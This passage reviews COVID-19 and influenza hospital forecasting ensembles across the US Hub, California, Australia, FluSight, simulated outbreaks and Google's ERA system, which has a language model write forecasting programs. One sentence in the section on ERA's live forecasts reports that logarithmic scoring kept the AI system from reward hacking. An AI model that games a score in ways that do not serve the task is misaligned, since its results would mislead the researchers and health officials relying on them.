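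A single bad model can also distort a pool. If one of ten equally weighted models forecasts absurdly high values, the pool gives those values 10% of its probability, and the upper end of its 95% interval falls among them. The median of quantiles would hardly change.

Pooling could have helped on 3 January 2022, when the ensemble's interval for 28 January had a lower bound of 24,700 admissions and actual admissions that week averaged 17,319. With seven equally weighted models, a single model that gave an 18% chance of 17,319 admissions or fewer would have lowered the bound to that level. But if no model gave an early decline a serious chance, no way of combining the models would have predicted it.

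### Recalibration from past errors

In 2021, the Hub's researchers began exploring recalibration, which adjusts the ensemble's intervals after the ensemble is built. It widens or narrows new intervals based on how far past outcomes fell from the central forecast.

Suppose an ensemble forecasts 100 admissions, with a 95% interval of 70–130, or 30 either side. If 95% of outcomes in recent calm months fell within 80% of the distance from the forecast to the end of its interval, recalibration would narrow this interval to 76–124. If a surge then brought 190 admissions, the outcome would be 66 above the interval, rather than 60 above the original one. After enough misses of this size, recalibration would widen the interval to 10–190, by which time the surge might be over.

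The delay grows with the horizon, because nobody can score a 28-day forecast until 28 days have passed. On 3 January 2022, the latest 28-day forecasts that could be scored were from early December, and many of the recent misses were too low. A method that corrected each end of the interval separately could therefore have raised the upper end just before admissions fell far below the forecast. A longer record would include more turning points, but the Hub's admissions ensemble had existed for only 13 months.

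### Weights that change with the phase of the epidemic

If some models forecast better during growth and others during decline, an ensemble could use different weights for each phase. Ray and colleagues consider this the most promising direction for models with a track record across several waves.

*Prediction of infectious disease epidemics via weighted density ensembles* (2017), an earlier influenza study, similarly gave more weight to a seasonal time-series model as each season progressed, because that model improved as data accumulated. At the national level, it gave less weight over the same period to a method based on past seasons. Influenza returns almost every winter, so the researchers had many seasons to learn these patterns from. By January 2022, however, forecasters had seen only a handful of COVID-19 waves, with different variants and levels of immunity.

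In *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt ensemble weights more quickly. They borrowed methods from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. A good strategy favours the machines that have paid well lately but keeps trying the others. They applied this to ten models of national US case counts in three waves, including July to October 2021.

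In Karami and colleagues' study, the best adaptive ensemble had an average WIS 3.7% lower than equal weights, but it won in only 6 of 12 combinations of wave, training data and horizon. In the Delta wave, simple smoothing methods beat every ensemble in all four combinations. The researchers used final, corrected data and based the weights on how well each model fitted the recent past, which is easier than forecasting. They describe adaptive weighting as a complement to simple averaging rather than a replacement.

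Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) tested phase-dependent weights more directly in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*. They simulated 324 outbreaks and used 14 models to forecast the number of patients in hospital 7 and 14 days ahead. They then divided the forecasts into five groups by the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. For each group, their adaptive ensemble used the five models with the best average rank and gave higher-ranked models more weight.

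The models' strengths did depend on the phase. One statistical model ranked near the top when infections were spreading fast but much lower when transmission was low. Béchade and colleagues tested six ensembles on simulated outbreaks kept out of the training, and the adaptive ensemble ranked best, with the median close behind.

The order changed on real COVID-19 data from 2020 for Sweden, France, the Czech Republic, Belgium and the United States. The median ranked better on WIS at both horizons, and its average error at 14 days was 27%, compared with 56% for the adaptive ensemble. The adaptive ensemble still did better in 40% of the individual 14-day comparisons, so its higher average error may come largely from a smaller number of large errors.

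The reproduction number is also a flawed guide to weights because it shows whether infections are growing now, and it can be well above 1 both at the start of a wave and shortly before its peak. An ensemble that favours growth models whenever the number is high would keep favouring them until infections had slowed.

Béchade and colleagues found that disagreement between the component forecasts can warn of error sooner than past errors can, because forecasters can measure it on the day they make a forecast. In the simulations, it had a correlation of 0.51 with the median ensemble's percentage error at 7 days, though wide disagreement sometimes came before an accurate forecast. When the models agreed closely, the error was usually small, but in a real surge they could also agree because they all expected the same growth to continue.

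## Other ensembles under rapid change: California, Australia and influenza

The Hub's trouble during surges could have come from its own design, which relied on open submissions and a changing set of models. Ensembles with other organizers, targets and diseases help to test that. Forecasts of local hospital admissions in England and the European Hub's case forecasts showed similar weaknesses. Three more ensembles and a set of simulated outbreaks broaden the comparison.

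| Setting | Target | Horizon tested | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| California counties | COVID-19 patients in hospital each day | 7, 14 and 21 days | Median, then smoothed |
| Australian states and territories | New COVID-19 cases each day | 1 to 28 days | Equal-weight average of probabilities |
| US states, influenza | New admissions each week | 1 to 4 weeks | Equal-weight median |
| Simulated outbreaks | Patients in hospital each day | 7 and 14 days | Six kinds, including the median |

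### Patients in hospital as a forecast target

The number of patients in hospital changes more smoothly than daily admissions because most of today's patients were already there yesterday. If $A(t)$ is the number of admissions on day $t$, and $G(k)$ is the share of patients still in hospital $k$ days after admission, the number in hospital is

$$P(t) = \sum_{k \ge 0} A(t-k)\,G(k).$$

If a hospital admits 100 patients a day and each stays ten days, it has 1,000 patients. A day with 150 admissions raises admissions by 50% but the number of patients by only 5%, so weekend dips and other daily noise almost disappear from the patient count.

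This inertia also protects forecasts, but only for about as long as a typical stay. Suppose admissions remain at 100 a day, while a forecaster expects them to jump to 200 tomorrow and stay there. The admissions forecast is 100% too high from the first day. The forecast of patients in hospital takes ten days to become equally wrong:

| Days ahead | 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast patients | 1,100 | 1,300 | 1,700 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
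| Actual patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Error | 10% | 30% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The number of patients in hospital also peaks later than admissions, so falling admissions can signal that peak a few days ahead. A good one-week forecast of patients in hospital is therefore weak evidence that the same model could forecast admissions.

### County forecasts in California

In June 2020, California's health department launched CalCAT, a public tool that collected COVID-19 forecasts, mostly from academic groups. State officials used these forecasts alongside other evidence in decisions such as bringing back a mask mandate when Omicron emerged. In *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts*, White, McCorvie and colleagues (2023) tested the tool's forecasts of the number of patients in hospital for 55 of the state's 58 counties between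 February 2021 and February 2022.

The study compared four component models, the ensemble, and a baseline that repeated the past week's average. It scored only central forecasts because teams had submitted intervals at different probability levels. Its main measure was the average error over the first 14 days as a percentage of the county's normal hospital capacity. This is more lenient than the error on day 14 alone because it includes the first days, which are easier to forecast.

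Errors varied most in the Omicron period and at longer horizons. During Omicron, most models typically forecast too few patients but occasionally forecast far too many. The ensemble's standing depended on the method of comparison:

| Period | Counties where the ensemble had the best total score | Model with the best median rank |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, 22 April–1 June 2021 | 17 of 55 | COVID NearTerm |
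| Delta, 21 June–1 September 2021 | 21 of 55 | COVID NearTerm |
| Omicron, 21 December 2021–1 February 2022 | 22 of 55 | LEMMA |

The total score gave a model $1-(r-1)/n$ points for each day it ranked $r$ among $n$ models, and zero for each day it had no forecast. Suppose model A forecasts on six days out of ten and ranks first of five each time, with the ensemble second. On the other four days, the ensemble ranks first of four. Model A totals 6 points and the ensemble 8.8, even though model A ranked higher on every day that both forecast.

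When White and colleagues compared models only on the counties and dates they shared, COVID NearTerm and LEMMA both beat the ensemble. COVID NearTerm (Olshen, Garcia and colleagues, *COVIDNearTerm*, 2022) is an autoregressive model that predicts the next two to four weeks. LEMMA is a compartmental model fitted to admissions, patients in hospital, deaths, cases and antibody surveys. It had the lowest error in many regions from 13 January 2022, about when national admissions peaked. Using admissions data may have helped it respond to the change in trend, but White and colleagues did not test this.

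This differs from the Hub's results for the Omicron wave, when no individual team's model beat the equal-weight ensemble. One likely reason is that CalCAT had so few models. With two forecasts, the median is their average, so one bad forecast can shift it a lot. Some groups also paused their forecasts to recalibrate for Omicron, which left the ensemble with fewer models when conditions were changing fastest.

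COVID NearTerm had the best statewide record, but it would not have suited every county. It made no forecasts for the rural north. Simple Growth, a model that assumed cases would keep growing at their current rate, ranked fourth overall but first in 12 counties. During Omicron, it did particularly well in the rural north, where fewer other models made forecasts.

Small counties had larger and more variable ensemble errors relative to their hospital capacity. Fewer models covered them, and chance matters more when numbers are small. If patients arrive independently, even a perfect forecast will typically miss by about 20 patients, or 5%, in a county that expects 400, and by about 2, or 50%, in a county that expects 4.

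White and colleagues also tried to predict which model would do best in each county on each date. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The most useful predictors were vaccination coverage, the reproduction number and its recent change, the county's population and the mix of variants. For 14-day forecasts, it picked the best model 66% of the time.

That result probably overstates what a forecaster could have achieved. The analysis drew on the whole year, whereas a forecaster in January 2022 would have had only earlier waves to learn from. If neighbouring days from the same county fell into both the training and test data, the method could also have scored well by learning which model was most accurate there that week. It also predicted only which model would be most accurate, not how large the error would be, so a county could not have used it to tell when all the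 models were about to fail.

### Australia's first Omicron peak

Australia's ensemble had a much more controlled design than the Hub's. In *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*, Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026) evaluate about 100,000 forecasts of daily cases that they produced under a government contract between July 2020 and December 2022. Four teams took part at different times, and the ensemble contained three models on average. The researchers met every week to examine each model's latest forecasts and left out versions they considered unreliable.

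Each team supplied 2,000 simulated paths of daily cases for each state or territory, and the ensemble drew equally from the teams. This amounts to averaging the teams' probabilities, which later gave wider and better-calibrated intervals in Shandross and colleagues' influenza comparison. Whole paths also contain information that the Hub's separate daily quantiles lack. In September and October 2020, the consortium counted the paths that fell below Victoria's thresholds for easing restrictions to give the state a probability of reaching each threshold by each date.

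The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which WIS approximates. For a forecast that gives probability $F(x)$ to $x$ cases or fewer, and an outcome $y$,

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big[F(x) - \mathbf{1}(x \ge y)\big]^2\,dx.$$

Moss and colleagues calculated the score on the logarithm of cases, so it measures relative error. The second row below shows how large an error would give a single-number forecast the same score.

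| | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.184 | 0.288 | 0.395 | 0.501 |
| Equivalent error, as a factor | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.48 | 1.65 |

Each extra week adds between 0.104 and 0.107 to the score. A constant error in the growth rate, as in the Delta example, would produce this pattern, because the logarithm of the resulting error factor rises by the same amount every week. The increase here corresponds to a growth-rate error of about 0.015 a day, averaged over calm and turbulent periods.

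Before Omicron, the intervals were close to the right width, with almost exactly half the outcomes falling inside the 50% intervals. In the first Omicron wave, caused by the subvariant BA.1, the intervals were too narrow. The forecasts were first too low and then too high, and cases peaked one to two weeks earlier than predicted. The same sequence appeared around other peaks, where forecasts made two to four weeks before a peak were more often too low and those made within a week of it tended to be too high.

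Averaging probabilities did not prevent this failure, because it widens the intervals only when models disagree, and the mechanistic models kept predicting a late peak even after their designers changed the assumptions. The ensemble contained more models on average in this period than in any other, so a shortage of models does not explain the failure well, although the range of two to four is too narrow to show much about the effect of size.

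Moss and colleagues point to three causes: the models overestimated vaccine protection against Omicron, the share of infections reported as cases changed quickly, and school holidays reduced contacts. Two teams tried different assumptions about immunity and reporting, which they expected to produce earlier and smaller peaks. But when they fitted the revised models to the cases reported so far, shifts in other estimates offset the new assumptions, and the forecasts hardly changed.

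For example, suppose one model assumes that a million people are susceptible and 60% of infections are reported as cases, while another assumes 1.5 million and 40%. If infections spread at the same initial rate in both, the second model has 1.5 times as many infections each day, but the share reported is two-thirds as large. The two curves of reported cases are therefore identical, including the peak. Correcting the reporting rate will leave a wrong peak unchanged if the estimate of the susceptible population can rise to compensate.

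The forecasts still had some value. Staff absences were disrupting food supplies, and governments wanted to know whether cases would keep rising for weeks or months. The forecasts correctly predicted a peak within weeks, although they got the date wrong.

Over the whole study, the ensemble came first or second for about two-thirds of the outcomes with at least one case, and in the top three for 98.7%. The second figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because an ensemble that averages the probabilities from three models must finish third or better when ranked against them. Under the CRPS formula, such an average cannot score worse than its worst component, since the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares.

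### Forecasting a rise while cases were falling

Five months after the BA.1 peak, the same consortium correctly forecast a turning point. Its forecasts reported on 11 June 2022, based on cases up to 31 May, predicted declines in every state and territory. On 16 June it received genetic sequencing data from New South Wales and used them to estimate how much faster the subvariant BA.5 was spreading than BA.1 and BA.2. The next forecasts predicted increases everywhere, although total cases showed no sign of rising. Cases began to rise later that month and peaked in July.

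Sequencing can reveal a coming rise because a total can fall while one part of it grows. Let $p$ be the new variant's share of cases, and let $r_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{old}}$ be the daily growth rates of the new and old variants. If both rates are steady,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}, \qquad r_{\text{total}} = p\,r_{\text{new}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{old}}.$$

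The first equation uses the change in the variant's share to calculate the difference between the growth rates. The second combines that difference with the growth of total cases to calculate each rate.

For example, suppose a state has 10,000 cases a day, falling by 1.2% a day. The new variant makes up 20% of cases now and 32% a week later. The first equation gives a difference in growth rates of 0.09 a day. The second gives growth rates of −0.03 for the old variants and +0.06 for the new one. The table compares a forecast that uses these rates with one that extends the decline in total cases.

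| Days ahead | Old variants | New variant | Total | Recent trend extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 7 | 6,500 | 3,000 | 9,500 | 9,200 |
| 14 | 5,300 | 4,600 | 9,900 | 8,500 |
| 21 | 4,300 | 7,100 | 11,300 | 7,800 |
| 28 | 3,500 | 10,700 | 14,200 | 7,100 |

By day 28, the first forecast is twice the second. A model that uses only the total would not detect the rise until the second or third week, and reporting delays could add several more days.

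The calculation assumes that both growth rates stay constant, so it cannot predict a peak. That helps explain why the consortium could succeed with BA.5 and fail with BA.1. The difficulty in June 2022 was predicting whether cases would rise at all, which forecasters could do with sequencing data. Cases were already clearly rising in January 2022, and forecasters had to predict when the rise would stop, which depended on immunity, behaviour and reporting.

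The BA.5 forecast counts as one success rather than eight, because the same variant caused the rise in all eight states and territories. It was also a forecast of cases, not hospital admissions. The consortium's case forecasts fed into separate forecasts of occupied hospital beds, which required further assumptions about how many cases would be admitted and how long they would stay.

### Influenza without a new variant

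CDC's FluSight project has a target closer to the Hub's, weekly influenza admissions in US states. It collects forecasts in the same 23-quantile format and combines them with an equal-weight median. Its baseline, like the Hub's, carries the latest value forward. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) reports that 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. Those counts include the ensemble, and the totals also include the baseline itself. Counting only the teams' own models, 5 of 21 beat the baseline in the first season and 11 of 16 in the second.

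| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble's rank by relative WIS | Second | Fifth |
| Ensemble's WIS | 13.9 | 51.7 |
| Baseline's WIS | 17.0 | 67.7 |
| Ensemble's relative WIS | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, 1 week ahead | 89% | 86% |
| Coverage, 2 weeks ahead | 86% | 82% |
| Coverage, 3 weeks ahead | 85% | 79% |
| Coverage, 4 weeks ahead | 83% | 78% |
| Lowest coverage in any week, 1 week ahead | 75% | 29% |
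| Lowest coverage in any week, 4 weeks ahead | 62% | 15% |

The ensemble fell from second to fifth place between the two seasons, and its WIS nearly quadrupled, but it improved slightly relative to the baseline. The second season was much larger, which raised every model's WIS, and more individual models did well. Only CMU-TimeSeries beat the ensemble in both seasons.

The ensemble also did at least as well as the baseline in more jurisdictions than any individual model did, with 47 of 52 in the first season and all 52 in the second. A state that couldn't tell in advance which model would work well there therefore had good reason to use the ensemble.

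National admissions rose from about 1,000 a week around the end of September 2022 to 26,600 in early December. They grew by roughly 40% a week for ten weeks, similar to the fastest growth of the Delta wave. Coverage was far below its average in the worst week for four-week forecasts, when the 95% intervals contained the observed admissions in only about 8 of the 52 jurisdictions. The ensemble's highest WIS for one-week forecasts came in late November, just before the peak.

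Mathis and colleagues note that emerging coronavirus variants made people's behaviour harder to predict, but they do not attribute these failures to a new variant of influenza. Teams had little past data on the new target, because hospitals did not have to report influenza admissions until February 2022. The pandemic had also changed people's behaviour and the timing of influenza, which peaked unusually late in one season and early in the next. Data revisions were probably a minor factor, because 83% of updates to state and territory counts in the second season changed the count by fewer than ten admissions.

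Wider intervals would have helped, and would have worsened scores only slightly in the milder 2021–22 season. That season, another ensemble, UMass-trends, had 95% intervals that contained 96% to 98% of outcomes at every horizon, and its relative WIS of 0.85 was almost as good as FluSight's 0.82. But in 2022–23 its coverage also dropped, to 91% one week ahead and 86% four weeks ahead. During the rise and peak of that season, only one model, LUcompUncertLab-humanjudgment, kept its coverage above 80%. Its name suggests that it drew on human predictions, but it submitted too few forecasts for the main evaluation, and high coverage alone doesn't show that its intervals were narrow enough to be useful.

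### Model error and surprise in simulated outbreaks

In a real epidemic, it is hard to tell whether a forecast failed because the model was wrong or because something unforeseeable happened. Béchade and colleagues could control many of the possible causes by simulating 324 outbreaks in a population of one million. They used Covasim, a program that simulates individual people and their contacts. They set each of four properties of the disease, such as the chance of severe illness, to its usual value, half of it or double it, which gave 81 combinations. They ran each combination with four patterns of contact: constant, seasonal, interrupted by lockdowns, and based on travel data from a Swedish region.

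No new variant appeared in these outbreaks, everyone was susceptible at the start, and the forecasters had complete hospital data with no delays. One compartmental model also started with the correct population size and the true average recovery times, so it avoided the main uncertainty of the Omicron wave, which was how many people were still susceptible. Its forecasts of the number of patients in hospital were still off by an average of 27% at 7 days and 50% at 14 days. A version that estimated the recovery times did only slightly worse, at 33% and 54%.

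Large errors are therefore possible without a new variant, bad data or unknown immunity. In these simulations, they came from both model error and unpredictable events. The compartmental model assumed that people mix evenly and that transmission stays constant, but the simulated people had structured networks of contacts, and in three-quarters of the outbreaks their contact rates changed over time. No model could have predicted the date of a future lockdown from past hospital counts.

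The published averages combine all four contact patterns, so they do not show how much each cause contributed to the error. Scoring the 81 outbreaks with constant contacts separately would exclude the effect of behaviour changes and leave mainly model error. Comparing those scores with scores for the lockdown outbreaks would give a rough measure of how much surprise added to the error.

In a further experiment, Béchade and colleagues delayed the case and mobility data supplied to two of the better models, and both became less accurate. The vector autoregression, which used cases as well as mobility, lost more accuracy than the compartmental model, which used only mobility. Random errors in the case counts also made the vector autoregression less accurate.

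The researchers then ran the same models on COVID-19 data from five countries in 2020. The table shows average percentage errors, excluding the worst 5% of each model's forecasts.

| Model | Simulated, 7 days | Simulated, 14 days | Real, 7 days | Real, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (average of the past week) | 55% | 100% | 26% | 38% |
| Exponential growth or decline | 17% | 39% | 22% | 49% |
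| Compartmental model with mobility | 21% | 41% | 21% | 44% |
| Vector autoregression | 31% | 110% | 22% | 44% |

On the real data, 15 of the 19 models and ensembles beat the baseline, which assumes no change, at 7 days, but only the median ensemble and one compartmental model did at 14 days. The compartmental model with mobility was almost as accurate on real data as on simulated data, and the vector autoregression was much more accurate at 14 days. But the baseline improved even more, probably because the number of patients changed more slowly in the real epidemics. As a result, an error of about 40% at 14 days was far better than the baseline in the simulations but slightly worse than the baseline on the real data.

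## The Hub since November 2024 and forecasting programs written by AI

The original Hub stopped in May 2024, and CDC reopened it that November in a different format. The new Hub's forecasts provide a second real-time test of the median ensemble, although in much smaller waves than Delta and Omicron. Researchers at Google have also used them as a benchmark for an AI system that writes forecasting programs.

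### The pause and the new format

CDC's *Previous COVID-19 Forecasts* (2024) attributes the pause to work on the Hub's infrastructure. Forecasters also lost their main source of data at about the same time. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) omits hospital data from 28 April to 1 November 2024, when hospitals did not have to report them. Forecasts resumed in the week ending 23 November. CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics now runs the Hub.

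Under the rules in CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub*, teams predict weekly admissions instead of daily ones, so weekend dips no longer affect the scores. Each Wednesday they forecast the current week and the next three. The latest data end on the previous Saturday, so the longest forecast reaches four weeks past the last reported week. CDC's public page shows forecasts for only the first three of those weeks. Teams can also submit simulated paths of admissions, as the Australian teams did. In June 2025 the Hub added an optional second target, the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19. Admissions tend to lag this share by one to two weeks.

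The official forecast is still an equal-weight median. In mid-October 2026, 12 groups contributed 13 admissions forecasts to it, about as many as in 2021. The data behind these forecasts were less complete than during the earlier surges, when more than 95% of hospitals typically reported each day. In 33 of the 52 jurisdictions (the states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico), fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported full data for the latest week.

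### Accuracy in 2024–25

NFIDD's *Evaluating real-world outbreak forecasts*, material for a course on outbreak forecasting, scores forecasts from the new Hub's first 33 weeks, up to July 2025. The table shows the ensemble, the baseline and six of the nine individual models that made at least 60% of the possible forecasts. The WIS columns include only forecasts for the 52 jurisdictions, while the coverage columns also include national forecasts.

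| Model | WIS | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight ensemble | 25.6 | 0.77 | 56% | 91% |
| UMass-ar6_pooled | 29.0 | 0.87 | 58% | 92% |
| UMass-gbqr | 29.1 | 0.87 | 46% | 84% |
| CEPH-Rtrend_covid | 31.8 | 0.96 | 46% | 83% |
| Baseline | 34.3 | 1.00 | 63% | 85% |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 33.9 | 1.02 | 51% | 90% |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 36.2 | 1.21 | 30% | 64% |
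| CMU-climate_baseline | 71.8 | 2.17 | 49% | 93% |

(CMU-TimeSeries has a lower WIS than the baseline but a worse relative WIS because it missed a week, which the pairwise comparison corrects for.)

The ensemble beat every individual model in the table, and only three of the nine beat the baseline. The best of them, UMass-ar6_pooled, is a simple autoregressive model that uses the past six weeks of admissions. The worst, CMU-climate_baseline, forecasts from the same weeks of earlier years, which works badly for a disease without a regular season.

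The ensemble's relative WIS of 0.77 is close to the 0.75 that Gerding and colleagues found for two-week forecasts during Omicron, so it did about as well against the baseline in a mild season as in the largest surge. But its intervals were much more reliable in the mild season. Interval width made up 49% of its WIS in 2024–25, counting national forecasts, and penalties for misses made up the rest. In Wang and colleagues' Omicron test, width made up only 27%.

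Delphi's *season summary 2025* also ranks the ensemble first among the models that submitted regularly. From November to mid-May, the ensemble's average WIS was 35.2, compared with 37.8 for UMass-ar6_pooled and 44.8 for Delphi's own entry, CMU-TimeSeries.

One of Delphi's other models did better than the ensemble in the group's scoring over the season. It trains on similar weeks of past years and adds data on emergency department visits. A version without the visit data was less accurate, so the data probably helped. Most of the benefit was at short horizons, as expected from a signal that leads admissions by a week or two.

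### Errors around the peak

Delphi also compared errors by phase. It defined each state's peak phase as the time between the first and last weeks when admissions were above half their maximum. Forecasts were worst in this phase, better during the rise and best during the decline. Almost no model made any very accurate forecasts around the peak. Delphi put 11 places, including California, Florida and New York, in a separate group because they stayed near their maximum for most of the season.

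Part of this pattern is automatic, since WIS rises with the number of admissions. The phases can also be identified only in hindsight, so scoring forecasts by phase raises the forecaster's dilemma again. Still, the direction of the errors shows that models do not always extend growth for too long. Delphi's influenza forecasts predicted the decline far too early, whereas its best COVID-19 forecasts were too quick to predict increases in Texas and California.

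### A system that writes forecasting programs

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, tested Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) on the Hub's 2024–25 admissions forecasts, along with tasks from other sciences. ERA searches for the program with the lowest WIS:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives a description of the task, the data and the scoring rule, and writes a program in Python.
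2. ERA runs the program and scores its forecasts for past weeks that were not in the training data.
3. ERA picks one of the programs written so far, and the language model tries to improve it.
4. After 2,000 programs, ERA keeps the one with the best score.

Always rewriting the current best program could limit the search to small changes in one design. ERA therefore picks the program $u$ with the highest value of

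$$R(u) + \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V(u)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of programs so far, and $R(u)$ is the program's rank, scaled from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. $V(u)$ is one plus the number of programs descended from it, and $N$ is the sum of $V$ over all programs. Suppose $n$ is 100 and $N$ is 900. A program with a rank of 0.90 and 28 descendants scores 0.90 + 0.30/30 = 0.91. A program with a rank of 0.80 and no descendants scores 0.80 + 0.30/2 = 0.95, so ERA develops that one next.

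The search can also start from a written idea. Aygün and colleagues gave ERA short public descriptions of eight Hub models, and six of its versions beat the originals. A language model then compared these programs in pairs, and ERA used the comparisons to write hybrids. Of 26 hybrids, 11 beat both of the programs they combined. Some successful hybrids used past seasons for the general level and machine learning for short-term departures from it. Others combined an estimate of how fast the virus was spreading with an autoregressive model.

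Fourteen programs beat the Hub's ensemble: ten hybrids, one of the eight reimplemented models, and three based on ideas from other Google AI tools. Nine AI-written programs did not beat the baseline. This comparison covered only three forecast dates (5, 12 and 19 April 2025), after the winter wave had passed in most states. With so many programs and so few weeks, some could have beaten the ensemble by luck.

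The features that might matter most in a surge also could not be tested in those weeks. *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), a commentary by a former Hub forecaster, describes an AI-written program that simulated thousands of possible futures, including some with new variants. Allowing for a new variant would not have helped in April 2025.

Aygün and colleagues also ran a test over the whole season. For each forecast period, ERA searched again and selected a program using the preceding six weeks. Its average WIS was 25.9, an 11% improvement on the ensemble's 29.1. This method is like a weighted ensemble that gives all the weight to the model with the best recent record, so it carries the same risk near a peak.

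### How revised data produced the 11% gain

The season-long test was retrospective, and ERA's programs used data as they stood on 1 May 2025. The Hub's teams had only the counts available each week, many of which later changed. Suppose a state first reports 60 admissions and later corrects the figure to 100. A forecast of no change would be 60 in real time but 100 with the corrected data. If 100 patients are admitted the following week, the real-time forecast is 40 too low, while the same method applied to the corrected data has no error.

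In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) used forecasts shared by Aygün and colleagues to check how much this leakage mattered. They grouped the forecasts by how much the latest available count later changed.

| Later change in the latest count | Share of forecasts | ERA's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
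| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All forecasts | 100% | 0.89 |

Where the data hardly changed, ERA and the ensemble were equally accurate. The nine largest revisions, out of 1,430 combinations of place and week, accounted for 20% of ERA's total advantage. Another large part, 28%, came from the forecasts of 28 December alone, when holiday reporting was unreliable. (Some of the nine revisions may fall in that week.)

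Bracher and Funk conclude that revisions explain almost all of the gain. ERA's advantage does not always grow with the size of the revision, so a small real improvement remains possible. Delphi also found that corrected data made little difference to one of its COVID-19 models, though they improved the influenza version by about 20%. The effect appears to depend on the model, but Bracher and Funk's comparison is more direct because it uses ERA's own forecasts.

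Revisions are a bigger problem for tests on recent seasons than for tests on Delta and Omicron. In 2024–25, only a fifth of the latest counts were within 1% of their final value, whereas about 80% of figures in the older daily series never changed after their first release.

### Live forecasts in 2025–26

Live forecasting removes this advantage because no one has the corrected data yet. By July 2025 the Hub held 12 weeks of forecasts from an entry called Google_SAI-Ensemble. In NFIDD's comparison of all the models, its relative WIS is 1.06, against 0.73 for the Hub's ensemble, but 12 weeks are too few for a reliable ranking. Google Research (2026) says it joined the COVID-19 Hub in late 2025, so the early entries may have been trials of a different version.

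The AI-written programs did much better the next season. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports live forecasts for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), in which an ensemble of these programs consistently matched or beat CDC's hub ensembles. Bracher and Funk accept this result and note that the method had changed substantially, from choosing one program to combining several. That change should make the system less dependent on whichever program did best in the last few weeks.

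The live result is strong evidence that AI-written programs can match expert teams in an ordinary season. Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19, consulted on the project and co-wrote the paper. This is a potential conflict of interest, but the Hub's files are public, so anyone can rescore them.

The choice of score matters more for surges. Google Research's published rankings use WIS on the logarithm of admissions, so they measure relative error, as the Australian evaluation did. Using the logarithm can change a model's standing considerably. In 2024–25, with national forecasts included, CMU-TimeSeries was 7% worse than the baseline on ordinary WIS but 24% better on the logarithmic version.

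Martinson and colleagues found that logarithmic scoring kept their system from reward hacking, or raising a score in ways that do not serve its purpose. Logarithmic scoring also measures errors in growth well, but it gives no extra weight to the peak, when hospitals need the most beds.

### Recent waves compared with Delta and Omicron

CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* gives peak admission rates for the three most recent waves it covers. The table compares them with the Delta and Omicron rates, calculated from the White House averages and a US population of 333 million. The recent figures come from a different surveillance system, so the comparison is approximate.

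| Wave | Peak weekly admissions per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| Delta, summer 2021 | 26 |
| Omicron, winter 2021–22 | 45 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 4.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 2.6 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 2.0 |

Omicron's peak was therefore about 11 times as high as the largest recent one, and Delta's about six times.

The recent waves were also slower. In Delphi's data for winter 2024–25, the first and last weeks above half the peak were about 13 weeks apart, averaged across places, compared with five weeks for national admissions during Omicron. Places with no clear wave lengthen the 13-week average, but the difference is still large.

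The ensemble had to allow for less growth in the summer 2025 wave than during Delta and Omicron. CDC's *COVID-19 Hospital Admissions Forecast* (2025) reported 4,700 admissions in the week ending 26 July and forecast about 6,000 for the week ending 9 August, with a likely range of 3,000 to 8,000. The central forecast implied growth of about 13% a week, and the top of the range about 30%. Admissions grew by 41% a week early in Delta and by 64% in Omicron's fastest week. At the growth rate of the two weeks after Christmas 2021, admissions would have risen from 4,700 to about 10,200 in two weeks.

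These published results don't cover any change of variant comparable to Delta or Omicron. CDC reports that, as of 4 May 2026, no new variant able to evade existing immunity had reached high levels in that season's clinical surveillance. CDC was watching one candidate, BA.3.2, which was not the main variant in the United States. Hospitals reported 3,800 admissions in the week ending 10 October 2026, compared with about 150,000 in Omicron's peak week.

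Even without such a variant, the size of a wave was hard to predict months ahead. In August 2025, CDC expected the winter peak to be similar to or higher than the previous one, but it was less than half as high. The agency's scenario models got the timing about right. Possible explanations for the low peak include immunity from the summer wave, milder variants and less testing in hospitals.

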